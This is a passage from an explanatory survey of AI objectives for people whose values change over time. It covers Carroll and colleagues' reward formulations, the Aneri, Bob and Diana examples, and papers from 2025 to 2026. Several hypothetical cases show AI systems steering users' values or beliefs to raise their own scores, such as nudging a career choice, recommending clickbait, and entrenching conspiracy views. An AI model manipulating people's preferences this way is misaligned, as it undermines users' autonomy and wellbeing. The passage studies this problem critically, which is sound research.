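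| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, provided that values develop as they would have without the system | Diagonal view with influence forbidden | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, for the next step only | Present values, without foresight | Makes systems less capable and still permits some harmful influence |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Objective values or an ideal adviser | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still push people away from it |
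| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Unanimity among possible selves | Often allows nothing except inaction |

The first objective shows what happens when someone who can change people applies the diagonal view. Suppose Aneri's values take two years to change in the police, and we score every year by her values at the time. Police work gets 3 in each of the first two years and 7 in each later year, while conservation gets 6 throughout. Over eight years both total 48. Over any longer career police work scores higher, so a system planning her whole working life would steer her there. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for simple cases with two cognitive states and a change that can't be reversed. If the best long-run average after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change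 about.

Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait, for example, increases a reader's enjoyment at the next step but reduces it later by destroying their trust, so only a short-sighted system would recommend it.

The initial-reward objective protects Bob as he is now, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his values, it would keep him one. It can also harm the self it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI assistant could give him the push he needs. Once he became a poet, he would hate the life, but a system that still followed his initial ambition would keep encouraging him to write.

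ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, permits a policy only if every self the person might become would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the permitted policies, it picks one that can't be improved for any self without making things worse for another. It resembles the test that requires approval both before and after a nudge, and it has the same drawback, as in Bob's case, where only doing nothing qualifies.

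Carroll and colleagues regard Pettigrew's rule as significant progress, although none of the eight quite matches it. They doubt that designers could choose the weights in practice and note that a system that reset the weights at every decision could make inconsistent plans.

Their most important argument uses a second story with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once energised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would side with the energised Diana and the unconverted Bob. But because the two cases have the same mathematical structure, any objective that depends only on that structure must treat them alike. Burri's pair, Fernando and Fernanda, showed the same problem with weights that ignore what the values are about. A designer can make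 an exception for one known case, but a general-purpose assistant will meet many cases that nobody has labelled.

These small invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often real systems fail. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows what each self values, so ignorance can't explain the difficulties they describe. They don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

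### Work since 2024

Later papers explore the difference between Bob and Diana by asking why a preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) examines people's moral judgements over repeated sessions. In two groups, the models fitted to people's decisions gradually became more certain and used fewer features of each case. An AI system should probably follow the participants' earlier judgements if they had stopped weighing all the information, but their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. Their choices can look the same in both cases. Aneri faces a similar problem in working out whether contented officers have learned something about the job or just got used to it.

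*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI systems should not aim to satisfy expressed preferences, because a system could do so by changing what people want. It also argues that people have preferences at several levels and over different spans of time, and that it is unclear which should have authority. This widens the problem that Carroll and colleagues described, since a designer must choose between levels as well as between times. Deferring to higher-order preferences won't settle the choice, since they can change too.

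*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies the work of Paul and Pettigrew to AI assistants. An assistant that learns only from a user's past preferences gives no weight to the user's future selves, and it may keep the user from experiences that would help them grow. The paper proposes that the assistant quickly update its picture of the user's values, which may partly prevent those values from becoming locked in.

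Fast updating would help Aneri if she had already joined the police and her assistant still treated her as an applicant. It helps much less before she chooses, because the assistant can then learn from her only the values she holds as an applicant. The values she would hold as an officer still get no weight in her decision about whether to join. And if the assistant's suggestions led her to join, updating quickly would mean adopting values it had helped to produce.
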